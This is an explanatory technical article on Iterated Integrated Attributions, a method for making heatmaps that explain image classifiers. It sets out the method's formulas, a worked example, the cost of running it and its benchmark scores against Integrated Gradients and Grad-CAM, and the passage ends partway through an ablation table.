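# Iterated Integrated Attributions: Oren Barkan and colleagues' method for explaining image classifiers

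## What do heatmap explanations show, and what did IIA set out to change?

Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that classifies images. Given a trained network, a photograph and a class such as "tabby cat", it produces a heatmap that is brightest where the photograph contributed most to the network's score for that class. Oren Barkan and Yehonatan Elisha of The Open University developed it with Yuval Asher, Amit Eshel and Noam Koenigstein of Tel Aviv University. They presented it in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2023. IIA builds on Integrated Gradients (IG), a 2017 technique that averages measurements over a series of images running from a blank picture to the real one. IIA also averages over versions of the network's internal states.

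### From an image to a class score

A computer represents a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier passes these numbers through a chain of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous one. The last layer produces one number, the class score, for each class the network can recognise, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically has 1,000 classes. A final step, softmax, can convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

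A gradient measures how sensitive the class score is to a small change in one value, such as a pixel's. If a tiny increase in the pixel's value raises the score by six times as much, the gradient for that pixel is 6. If the score does not change, the gradient is 0. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels and for the values inside the network, so a researcher can also see how the score would respond if one of those internal values were slightly higher.

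Those internal numbers represent different things in different types of network. In a convolutional network (CNN), each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter, or channel, produces an activation map, a grid of values that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to parts of objects. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers (a token), and adds one extra token that it uses to classify the image. Its layers mix information between tokens, and the attention matrix contains the mixing weights. Each row shows how much one token draws on every token, including itself, and the row adds up to one. A layer usually has several such matrices, one for each of its "attention heads".

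An attribution map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score for its contribution to the model's output for one class. It does not show what the network computed from those pixels or patches. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and acknowledged that it does not explain how input features interact or what logic the network follows. Researchers also disagree about what a good map should contain. As Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, it might cover the whole object, which tends to please human viewers, or only the few spots that determine the decision.

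### Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution map is the gradient itself, which can be zero even for an input that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated this serious flaw with a network that has a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, even though the output depends on nothing else. Something similar happens when a real classifier is already confident, because more evidence for the class barely changes the score.

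IG avoids the flat spot by measuring the gradient all the way along a path. The path starts at a reference, an image that stands for missing information (usually all black), and runs in a straight line to the real image. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the image, $\mathbf{r}$ for the reference and $\phi_y$ for the score of class $y$. A point on the path is $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{r} + a(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r})$, where $a$ goes from 0 to 1. Let $\mathbf{g}(a)$ be the gradient of the score at that point, with one entry for each pixel value. Then

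$$\mathrm{IG} = (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}) \circ \int_0^1 \mathbf{g}(a)\, da .$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. In words: average each pixel's gradient along the path, then multiply it by the distance that the pixel travelled. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG} \approx (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}) \circ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{g}\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

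For a colour image, averaging over the three colour values then leaves one score per pixel.

In the one-input network with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. IG multiplies the average gradient, one half, by the change in the input, 2, and gets the correct score of 1. In practice, IG approximates this score with a sum over a finite number of steps. Five steps give 0.8 and fifty-one give about 0.98. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value.

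An example with two pixels makes the bookkeeping clearer. Let the image be $(1, 0)$. The network's one layer doubles both values, giving $(2, 0)$, and the class score is three times their sum, which is 6. Raising either pixel by a small amount raises the score by six times that amount, so the gradient is $(6, 6)$ at every point on the path. With a reference of $(0, 0)$ the pixels travelled distances of 1 and 0, and IG gives

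$$(1, 0) \circ (6, 6) = (6, 0).$$

The two attributions add up to 6, which is the model's score for the image minus its score for the reference. IG's attributions always add up to this difference, apart from the error introduced by using a finite number of steps. This property is called completeness. The second pixel gets an attribution of zero because it has the same value in the image and the reference, even though the score is just as sensitive to it as to the first pixel. With a black reference, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if its blackness matters to the class.

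Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the right total, but not that the total is divided correctly among the inputs. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a zero reference and the input $(1, 3)$, IG assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley–Shubik method, a cost-sharing rule from economics, assigns one half to each. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one seems "somewhat subjective". Any other path from the reference to the image would also give a complete map. They defended the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's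 uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms instead.

### Grad-CAM, and two kinds of blur

Grad-CAM appeared at about the same time and takes its information from inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the activation maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last. They compute the gradient of the class score, before softmax, with respect to every value in those maps. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ positions of map $A^k$ gives that map a single weight:

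$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial \phi_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The weighted maps add up to one grid, $L$. The ReLU discards negative values, which probably belong to other classes, and the last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In the two-pixel example, if we treat the doubled values $(2, 0)$ as one activation map, the gradient is 3 at both positions, so the weight is 3 and the result is $(6, 0)$. This matches IG only because the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it along a path or across positions gives the same value.

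In a real network the two methods produce very different pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because it combines class-specific information with some information about location, though not much. In VGG, a CNN popular at the time, the grid is 14 by 14, so for an image 224 pixels wide each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the grid smooths the edges of the blocks without adding detail. In their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM found the cat easily, but the map was too coarse to show why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular.

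IG has the opposite problem. It scores every pixel separately, and the result is grainy, with specks scattered over the background. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of this noise to the straight path. The gradients along it are often large in directions that have little to do with the change in the model's output. These stray gradients tend to point the same way from one step to the next, so they don't cancel out, and irrelevant pixels build up a score. *IDGI* (2023) identifies a related source of noise in the sum itself. Every step includes a direction along which the gradient adds nothing to the output but still adds to the map.

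Low faithfulness is a worse fault in an attribution map than coarseness or grain. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map reflects what the model actually used. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) examined a picture of a container that a network had correctly classified as "eggnog". Grad-CAM and IG (here with random noise as its reference) both highlighted the top of the container. But the network classified containers of similar shape and colour that lacked the packaging label as "water jug", so it seems to have relied on the label, which both maps missed. This example shows that a map can look sensible and be wrong, but it is a single picture from researchers with a competing method to present, so it is little evidence of how often such failures occur.

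The competing method, Blur IG, starts its path from a completely blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the user doesn't have to choose a separate reference. Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, instead bends the path by moving only the pixels with the smallest gradients, for instance the lowest tenth, towards their final values at each step.

### Methods for transformers

Vision transformers needed their own explanation methods, which were built on attention matrices. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced Attention Rollout for text models. It averages each layer's attention matrices over the heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the connections that carry every token forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. The calculation does not use a class score, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the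 same map whichever animal is being explained. Chefer and colleagues' Transformer Attribution sends relevance scores back from the chosen class through all the layers, multiplies them by the gradients of the attention matrices, and combines the positive results across layers. A few months later, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) simplified this into Generic Attention Explainability, which multiplies the gradients by the attention matrices instead of relevance scores and also handles transformers that combine text with images.

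All these methods predate IIA, but several are still used. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists Grad-CAM and IG in its review of explanation techniques, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies Attention Rollout to a vision transformer.

### The gap between the two approaches

Barkan and colleagues designed IIA to combine the strengths of IG and Grad-CAM. IG and its variants average along a path through versions of the input image, but they make no direct use of the activation maps, so Barkan and colleagues argued that they might overlook key features. Grad-CAM uses an internal layer, but it measures the gradient there only once, at the real image, where the score may already be flat. IIA was meant to average along a path through the input and, for each image on that path, along further paths through internal layers.

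Others had already narrowed this gap. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) computes a map much like Grad-CAM's for each of a series of images between a black reference and the real one, then averages the maps. On one CNN, this raised the share of the map's total weight that fell on the labelled object only from 60.08% to 60.41%, while the time per image rose from 11.3 to 54.8 milliseconds. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) moves the image along the same kind of path but multiplies each internal gradient by the change in its activation from one step to the next. The paper also describes a layer-level form of IG, which treats the activations of a hidden layer as if they were the input and runs the path there. Barkan and colleagues cite neither paper. IIA still differs from the two Grad-CAM hybrids, which were designed only for CNNs and in which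 only the image moves along a path of its own, with the internal values changing as a result.

Lucas and colleagues had described a difficulty with taking the path inside the network. A black image naturally represents "nothing there", but it is far less clear which activations in a hidden layer mean that a feature is absent. Layer-level IG also loses ordinary IG's guarantee that two networks with the same output for every possible input will receive the same attribution map.

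## How does IIA compute its heatmap?

IIA fades a network's internal values towards a reference, just as IG fades the image, so it also faces the difficulty of choosing that reference. Barkan and colleagues use simple conventions, fading each activation map in a convolutional network towards its own lowest value and the attention matrices in a vision transformer towards zero. IIA then runs the partly faded values through the rest of the network, measures gradients and averages the results.

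### The general formula

Suppose the network has $L$ layers, and count the image itself as layer 0. IIA splits each layer's computation into two functions so that it can change the values in between. The first function, $U^l$, takes the output of the previous layer, $\mathbf{h}^{l-1}$, and produces the values that IIA may fade:

$$\mathbf{u}^l = U^l(\mathbf{h}^{l-1}).$$

Write $\mathbf{d}^l = \mathbf{u}^l - \mathbf{r}^l$ for the distance between these values and the layer's reference, $\mathbf{r}^l$. IIA then moves the values part of the way towards the reference:

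$$\mathbf{v}^l = \mathbf{r}^l + (a_l)^{b_l}\,\mathbf{d}^l.$$

The second function, $V^l$, completes the layer's normal work and passes the result on:

$$\mathbf{h}^l = V^l(\mathbf{v}^l).$$

The number $a_l$ works like $a$ in IG. At 0 only the reference is left, and at 1 the layer has its real values. The exponent $b_l$ is a switch. IIA fades the layer when $b_l$ is 1, but when it is 0, $(a_l)^0$ equals 1 and the layer keeps its real values. The switch vector $\mathbf{b} = [b_0, \dots, b_L]$ therefore lists which layers have their own path. For layer 0 both functions leave their input unchanged, so $\mathbf{u}^0$ is the image $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{h}^0$ is the faded image.

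The attribution map for layer $l$ is a set of nested integrals:

$$\mathbf{m}^l_{\mathbf{b}} = \int_0^1 \cdots \int_0^1 \mathbf{d}^l \circ \Big(\int_0^1 \mathbf{q}^l \, da_l\Big) \cdots da_0 .$$

IIA averages the integrand $\mathbf{q}^l$, which can be any function of the values in layers 0 to $l$ and their gradients. It first runs one partly faded image through the network as far as layer $l$. In the innermost integral, it moves that layer from its reference to its full values and averages $\mathbf{q}^l$ along the way. IIA multiplies this average by the distance $\mathbf{d}^l$, then repeats the calculation for every other degree of fading in the earlier layers and averages the results. The distance has to stay inside the outer integrals because a darker image produces different activations.

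The formula includes only the distance at layer $l$. When $l$ is the last layer, the formula omits the distance each pixel travelled, and the path through the image only supplies a range of images to average over.

A computer replaces the integrals with sums of $n$ steps each:

$$\mathbf{m}^l_{\mathbf{b}} \approx \frac{1}{n^{\beta}} \sum_{k_0=1}^{n^{b_0}} \cdots\, \mathbf{d}^l \circ \Big(\sum_{k_l=1}^{n^{b_l}} \mathbf{q}^l\Big), \qquad a_j = \frac{k_j}{n}.$$

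The exponent $\beta$ is the number of switches set to 1. A layer whose switch is 0 has a sum with only one term, so it doesn't increase $\beta$.

IG is the special case of this formula with $l = 0$, $\mathbf{b} = [1, 0, \dots, 0]$, and the plain gradient as the integrand. Only the path through the image is left, and $\mathbf{d}^0$ is how much each pixel changes from the reference image to the real one. The map is this change times the average gradient along the path, which is IG's formula. The switches in $\mathbf{b}$ don't produce IG on their own, because with $l = L$ they give a coarse map of the last layer, averaged over faded images.

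### The version for convolutional networks

In a convolutional network IIA fades the activation maps at the end of a block of layers, so $V^l$ has nothing left to do. The integrand is the faded activation times its gradient:

$$\mathbf{q}^l = \mathbf{v}^l \circ \frac{\partial f_y(\mathbf{h}^L)}{\partial \mathbf{v}^l},$$

where $f_y$ is the class score that the network's final stage, the classification head, computes from the last layer. Barkan and colleagues reasoned that an activation shows where a filter has found its pattern, while the gradient shows how much that location matters to the class. They expected the best explanations from places where both are large and have the same sign. Grad-CAM also multiplies activations by gradients, but it first averages the gradient over the whole map. IIA keeps a separate gradient for each position.

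The reference for each activation map is a grid filled with that map's minimum value, which IIA recalculates for every faded image. This reference has a drawback similar to that of IG's black reference. The position with the lowest activation in a channel always gets zero from that channel, and a channel with the same value everywhere contributes nothing, however much the class score depends on it.

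Finally, IIA averages the scores over the channels to get a single grid, which it enlarges to the size of the image. In ResNet101, one of the CNNs that Barkan and colleagues tested, the last layer's grid is 7 by 7, so each value covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A map computed at this layer is therefore as coarse as Grad-CAM's and lacks IG's pixel-level detail, even though IIA uses a path through the image.

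### The version for vision transformers

In a transformer, IIA scales down the attention matrices. $U^l$ computes them as usual, IIA multiplies them by $a_l$, and $V^l$ uses the scaled matrices to mix information between tokens before it completes the layer. Barkan and colleagues chose zero as the reference because attention weights are always positive. Zero also has a natural meaning, because with an attention matrix of zeros, no token receives information from any other, and the layer's skip connection carries each one forward unchanged. At the steps between zero and the full matrix, each row adds up to $a_l$ instead of one, which never happens when the network runs normally.

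The integrand is Gradient Rollout, a modified form of Abnar and Zuidema's Attention Rollout. *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* gives the formula. For a transformer with $T$ layers, or blocks, let $A_t$ be the attention matrices of block $t$ and $G_t$ their gradients. Then

$$A'_t = I + E_h(A_t \circ G_t), \qquad \mathrm{GR} = A'_1 A'_2 \cdots A'_T .$$

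$E_h$ averages over the attention heads, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the skip connections. The gradients make the result specific to a class, unlike that of Attention Rollout. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023), which presents a closely related method, DIX, describes how the product becomes a heatmap. The method takes the classification token's row, drops its first entry (the token's link to itself) and arranges the remaining 196 values in a 14 by 14 grid.

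Despite its name, Gradient Rollout is closest to Chefer and colleagues' Generic Attention Explainability. The main difference is that the older method discards negative products before averaging over the heads. For transformers, IIA therefore mainly adds the averaging over faded images and faded attention.

The published description leaves two details unclear. Gradient Rollout is already averaged over the heads, but the distance $\mathbf{d}^l$ still has one matrix per head, so their shapes do not match, and Barkan and colleagues do not explain how to multiply them. The formula also starts its product with the first block. Abnar and Zuidema multiplied in the opposite order, which is the order needed to trace the classification token back from the last block to the image patches. The order may not matter much in practice, since Barkan and colleagues found that adding the matrices instead of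 multiplying them worked about as well.

### IIA2 and IIA3

The general formula allows a path through any combination of layers, but a network with $L$ layers has about $2^L$ combinations. Barkan and colleagues ran their full experiments on two of them:

- IIA2 fades the image and the last layer, so $\mathbf{b} = [1, 0, \dots, 0, 1]$.
- IIA3 also fades the layer before the last, so $\mathbf{b} = [1, 0, \dots, 0, 1, 1]$.

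IIA2 and IIA3 both use 10 steps per path and compute the integrand at the last layer, so IIA2 averages 100 terms and IIA3 averages 1,000. Barkan and colleagues chose the last layer because it combines the features found by all the earlier layers. They added the second-to-last layer because it also represents whole objects and is close to the final decision.

For some CNNs, using the last layer can give IIA a constant gradient. ResNet's classification head averages each activation map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so if the class score is the value before softmax, its gradient at the last layer is the same for every image and at every step. Neither path then yields a more informative gradient, and fading changes only the activations that IIA multiplies by the gradient. The flat spots that motivated IG do not occur in this part of the network. If the score is instead the probability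 after softmax, the gradient does vary along the paths.

### A worked example

The two-pixel network makes it possible to follow IIA2 by hand. The calculation below applies the convolutional formula and does not come from Barkan and colleagues' paper. The image is again $(1, 0)$, with activations of $(2, 0)$ and a score of 6. Both references are zero. (Zero is also the minimum of the activation map $(2, 0)$, so the published rule gives the same reference.)

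Fading the image gives $\mathbf{v}^0 = (a_0, 0)$. The layer doubles this to $\mathbf{u}^1 = (2a_0, 0)$, and fading the result gives $\mathbf{v}^1 = (2a_0a_1, 0)$. The gradient of the score at this layer is always $(3, 3)$, so the integrand is

$$\mathbf{q}^1 = (2a_0a_1, 0) \circ (3, 3) = (6a_0a_1, 0).$$

Averaging over $a_1$ replaces it with one half and leaves $(3a_0, 0)$. Multiplying by the distance $(2a_0, 0)$ gives $(6a_0^2, 0)$. The average of $a_0^2$ between 0 and 1 is one third, so the exact map is

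$$\int_0^1 (6a_0^2, 0)\, da_0 = (2, 0).$$

With 10 steps, $a_1$ takes the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and its average is 0.55 instead of 0.5. The average of $a_0^2$ is 0.385 instead of one third. The sum is therefore

$$(2 \times 6 \times 0.385 \times 0.55,\; 0) = (2.541, 0),$$

which is 27% too high. IG makes no such error in this example, because the gradient it averages is constant.

Neither result adds up to 6, so IIA as implemented lacks completeness. Multiplying every map by three would not fix this, because if the image is $(2, 0)$, the score doubles to 12 but the exact map quadruples to $(8, 0)$.

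The shortfall has two causes. If the integrand were the plain gradient, the calculation for each faded image would give $6a_0$, which is that image's score. Averaging over all the faded images, most of which have a much lower score than the real one, would give 3. The extra factor of the activation reduces this to 2. That factor also causes the quadrupling, because the activation now enters the formula twice, once in the integrand and once in the distance.

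In the DIX paper, Barkan and colleagues show that a path through a single layer is complete if the integrand is the plain gradient. They include the activation as an extra factor anyway, because it produced maps that looked better and scored better in their experiments.

Researchers disagree about how much this loss matters. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues argue in *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Grad-CAM does not guarantee it and still does well in many tests, while a map with the same value everywhere becomes complete if rescaled to the right total. *Not All CAMs Are Complete* takes the opposite view of Grad-CAM and its relatives, and its subtitle calls completeness "the key to faithfulness".

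Whether the missing completeness matters depends on how a reader uses the map. For the image $(1, 0.5)$, the activations are $(2, 1)$ and the score is 9. IG gives $(6, 3)$, which attributes two thirds of the score to the first pixel. IIA2 with zero references gives $(2, 0.5)$, which raises the first pixel's share to 80%. With the channel minimum as the layer's reference, it gives $(1.5, 0)$, and the second pixel appears to have contributed nothing. All three maps rank the pixels in the same order. A reader who only wants to know which parts of an image mattered most can usually ignore the missing completeness, but IIA's values can't be read as shares of the score.

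IIA2 can also change how positions rank by contribution. Suppose that in a linear model, one position has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3, and another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 8. They contribute 6 and 8 to the score. With zero references, IIA2 squares the activations and weights the two positions in the ratio 12 to 8, which reverses their order. Rescaling cannot undo this, because the extra factor, the activation, differs between positions.

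### What it costs to run

For a CNN, most of the 1,000 terms that IIA3 averages take little computation. IIA3 runs only 10 faded images through the network as far as the second-to-last layer. Fading that layer turns each image into 10 versions, and these 100 versions go through the last layer. Fading the last layer gives 1,000 versions, which only have to go through the classification head and back. In ResNet, the head is a tiny part of the computation. IG, by contrast, has to send gradients all the way back to the pixels at every step.

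Barkan and colleagues state that Grad-CAM, IG and IIA have comparable running times, and that IIA could in theory be faster than IG. They assume that a graphics processor (GPU) has enough memory to process all the versions in one batch, 100 for IIA2 and 1,000 for IIA3, and that the batch takes as long as a single forward and backward pass. However, once all of a GPU's processing units are busy, a batch twice as large takes about twice as long, even if it fits in memory.

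Published timings support the reasoning about gradients but not the claim that the three methods are equally fast. In *FAME* (2026), which compares explanation methods for face recognition, Grad-CAM and a variant of it were the fastest because their backward pass stops at the activation map. IIA saves time on CNNs in the same way. But *Extremal Contours* (2025) reports an average of 0.099 seconds per image for IG and 0.020 seconds for Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, on the same GPU. Neither paper includes timings for IIA. On CNNs, IIA should probably take no longer than IG with the same number of image steps, but several times as long as Grad-CAM.

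For transformers, Gradient Rollout removes the saving. Its formula contains the attention gradients of every block, including the first, so each term needs a backward pass through almost the whole network. Because fading the last layer changes those gradients, the 10 versions of one image cannot share a backward pass. The following table shows how many passes the published formulas require if the program reuses as much forward computation as possible.

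| Method, with 10 steps per path | Forward passes through most of the network | Backward passes through most of the network |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 10 | 10 |
| IIA2 on a CNN | 10 | 0 |
| IIA3 on a CNN | 10 | 0 |
| IIA2 on a transformer | 10 | 100 |
| IIA3 on a transformer | 10 | 1,000 |

Memory is also a problem. ViT-Base, the larger of the two transformers in the IIA experiments, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, and every attention matrix has 197 rows and 197 columns. In standard 32-bit precision, the attention gradients for 1,000 versions alone take up about 22 gigabytes. That would nearly fill the 24-gigabyte RTX 3090 GPU that *Extremal Contours* used. A smaller batch solves the problem but violates the assumption behind the claim of comparable running times.

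DIX's running time gives an idea of IIA's, because DIX uses the same Gradient Rollout but has only one path per layer. The supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* reports 0.4 seconds for DIX on ViT-Small and 0.03 seconds for Generic Attention Explainability, which needs only one backward pass. DIX computes Gradient Rollout 20 or 30 times per image, depending on the version, while IIA2 computes it 100 times, so IIA2 should be slower and IIA3 much slower still.

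A program could recover most of the saving by adding the matrices in Gradient Rollout instead of multiplying them, although Barkan and colleagues do not mention this. Each early block's contribution would then be proportional to its gradients, so the program could average the gradients over all the faded versions of an image before sending them back through the early blocks. Either version of IIA would need only 10 long backward passes.

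## How well did IIA score in its authors' tests?

IIA's extra computation is worthwhile only if its maps are more faithful than those of methods that need less computation. Barkan and colleagues tested it on three CNNs (ResNet101, DenseNet201 and ConvNext-Base) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small), using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, every method produced one map for the true class and one for the class the model predicted. The two maps differ only when the model is wrong.

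On the CNNs, Barkan and colleagues compared IIA with ten other methods. IG, Guided IG and Blur IG average gradients along a path through versions of the image. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Layer-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM all combine a layer's activation maps and differ mainly in how they weight them. Ablation-CAM, for instance, weights each map by how far the class score drops when that map is removed. The tenth method, FullGrad, combines gradients with respect to the image with gradients with respect to the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. On the transformers, they compared IIA with only two methods, Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability.

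The tests left out one strong candidate, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which applies thousands of random masks to an image and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. On ResNet50, it beat Grad-CAM by five points on insertion, a measure that Barkan and colleagues later used. But it needed 8,000 masked copies of every image, which would have taken a lot of computation for 50,000 images.

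### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced the deletion and insertion scores. Both test a map by changing the image and watching the classifier's response, so nobody has to decide in advance what a correct explanation looks like. In Barkan and colleagues' version, deletion works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record the probability of the class.
2. Rank the pixels by their scores in the attribution map.
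3. Set the top 10% of the pixels to zero, run the image again and record the new probability.
4. Remove the next 10%, and continue until no pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9, falls to 0.4 after the first step and 0.1 after the second, and is zero after that. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.095, or 9.5 on the 0-to-100 scale of the published tables. Another map with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and then zero has an area of 16.5. The first map is better by this measure because the pixels that the network needed were removed sooner.

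For insertion, the tester instead starts with an empty image, reveals the highest-scored 10% of the pixels first, and measures the area under the rising curve, so a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because the network can mistake a sharp-edged patch on an empty background for an object, such as an oval patch for a balloon. They noted that the blurred start raises every method's score. Barkan and colleagues set hidden pixels to zero, so their insertion scores can't be compared with those in the *RISE* paper. Grad-CAM scored 67.7 on ResNet50 in the *RISE* paper and 48.2 on ResNet101 in the IIA tests.

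Steps of 10% are large. A 224 by 224 image loses about 5,000 pixels in the first step, and the order of the pixels within that step has no effect on the score. For ResNet101, whose last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, the first step removes an area equal to about five of the 49 cells.

### The other six measures

*Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* defines six more measures:

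- Positive perturbation removes the highest-scored pixels first, as deletion does, but Chefer and colleagues, whose set-up Barkan and colleagues followed, tracked the network's accuracy instead of the class probability; lower is better.
- Negative perturbation removes the lowest-scored pixels first; higher is better.
- Average drop is the average percentage by which the network's confidence falls when the tester multiplies the image by its map; lower is better.
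- Confidence increase is the percentage of images for which the same multiplication raises the confidence; higher is better.
- The accuracy information curve starts from a blurred image, sharpens the highest-scored areas first, and plots accuracy against the amount of information restored; higher is better.
- The softmax information curve does the same with the class probability, as a proportion of its value for the original image; higher is better.

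The last two come from *XRAI* (2019) and estimate the amount of information from the size of the compressed image file. The supplement's description of the softmax curve is loose, so the definition above follows *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023).

The supplement also mistakenly says that lower is better for negative perturbation, right after explaining that a good map should preserve the model's accuracy as irrelevant pixels are removed. The main paper and Chefer and colleagues correctly say that higher is better.

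A map can get a perfect average drop score without explaining anything. If its value is 1 everywhere, it leaves the image unchanged and scores zero, the best possible result. Confidence increase partly corrects for this, because an unchanged image never raises the confidence. But a map that covers a large area still has an advantage on average drop over one that marks a few small spots.

### A large lead over IG and a small one over Grad-CAM

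The following table gives some of the deletion and insertion scores for the true class.

| Model | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | IG | 13.46 | 37.55 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 13.63 | 48.22 |
| ResNet101 | IIA2 | 12.82 | 48.05 |
| ResNet101 | IIA3 | 12.16 | 48.53 |
| ConvNext-Base | IG | 12.83 | 36.83 |
| ConvNext-Base | Grad-CAM | 13.32 | 46.21 |
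| ConvNext-Base | IIA2 | 11.24 | 50.91 |
| ConvNext-Base | IIA3 | 10.80 | 51.45 |
| ViT-Base | Transformer Attribution | 13.77 | 49.19 |
| ViT-Base | Generic Attention Explainability | 13.99 | 49.65 |
| ViT-Base | IIA2 | 13.12 | 50.49 |
| ViT-Base | IIA3 | 12.38 | 51.26 |

On ResNet101, IIA3 beat IG by 11 points on insertion, but it beat Grad-CAM, which needs only one backward pass, by just 0.31 points. IIA2 scored slightly below Grad-CAM. On ConvNext, IIA3 beat Grad-CAM by 5.2 points on insertion, but its lead over the best comparison method, Ablation-CAM (49.75), was only 1.7 points. The deletion scores were closer together, with IIA3 beating both IG and Grad-CAM by 1.3 to 2.5 points on these two networks.

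Some of IIA's advantage over IG on the two information curves may also come from the choice of reference. Barkan and colleagues say the reference is "usually" the zero image, which suggests that they used a black one. *XRAI* reports that IG did significantly better on those curves with a random reference, or with black and white references combined, than with black alone.

IIA's clearest advantage over the Grad-CAM family was on the two measures that multiply the image by its map. On ResNet101, multiplying by IIA2's map raised the network's confidence for 45.2% of images, compared with 38.4% for Grad-CAM++, the best comparison method on that measure. The average drop in confidence was 12.3% with IIA2 and 15.3% with Ablation-CAM, the best comparison method on the second measure.

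Barkan and colleagues state that IIA consistently outperforms every comparison method on every measure and architecture. This is almost true of IIA3. Eight measures, five models and two choices of class make 80 comparisons, and IIA3 beat the best comparison method in 79 of them. It tied with LIFT-CAM at 58.01 in the other, which was negative perturbation for the predicted class on DenseNet201. IIA2 fell behind at least one comparison method in eight cases, all on insertion or negative perturbation with ResNet101 or DenseNet201. However, the 80 comparisons overlap a great deal, because the maps for the predicted and true classes are identical whenever the model is right, and deletion and positive perturbation remove the same pixels in the same order.

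The tables have no error bars, but sampling error is probably not the main problem, because 50,000 images is a large sample. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) lists an insertion score of 0.27 for IG on ImageNet, with 0.23 in brackets, which looks like the standard deviation between images. That would give an average over 50,000 images a standard error of about 0.1 points on the 0-to-100 scale. A lead of one point would then be very unlikely to arise by chance, while a lead of 0.31 would be borderline unless a paired test on the same images showed otherwise. The choice of network makes a much bigger difference. IIA3 led Grad-CAM on insertion by 0.31 points on ResNet101, 0.67 on DenseNet201 and 5.24 on ConvNext, and three networks are too few to tell which lead is typical.

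Two details also matter to anyone reusing the transformer results. On ViT-Base, Transformer Attribution's perturbation scores match Chefer and colleagues' earlier published scores to two decimal places, so Barkan and colleagues either reproduced that experiment exactly or copied its results. If they copied the results, the comparison is fair only if they prepared the images and the model in the same way. On ViT-Small, Generic Attention Explainability's average drop is 36.98 for the predicted class and 64.72 for the true class. No other method's average drop differs by more than six points between the two, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

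### What each path contributes

Barkan and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed parts of IIA to see which ones improve the scores. One version fades only the image, and another fades only the last layer. A third fades the image and, instead of the last layer, the second-to-last. They tested all three on ResNet101 and ViT-Base, for the true class.

| Model | Version | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Confidence increase |
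|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Image only | 15.28 | 44.54 | 17.21 | 35.12 |
| ResNet101 | Last layer only | 14.36 | 45.38 | 15.30 | 39.59 |
| ResNet101 | Image and second-to-last layer | 10.32 | 46.82 | 38.46 | 21.08 |
| ResNet101 | IIA2 | 12.82 | 48.05 | 12.31 | 45.21 |
| ViT-Base | Image only | 16.31 | 45.86 | 34.39 | 25.78 |
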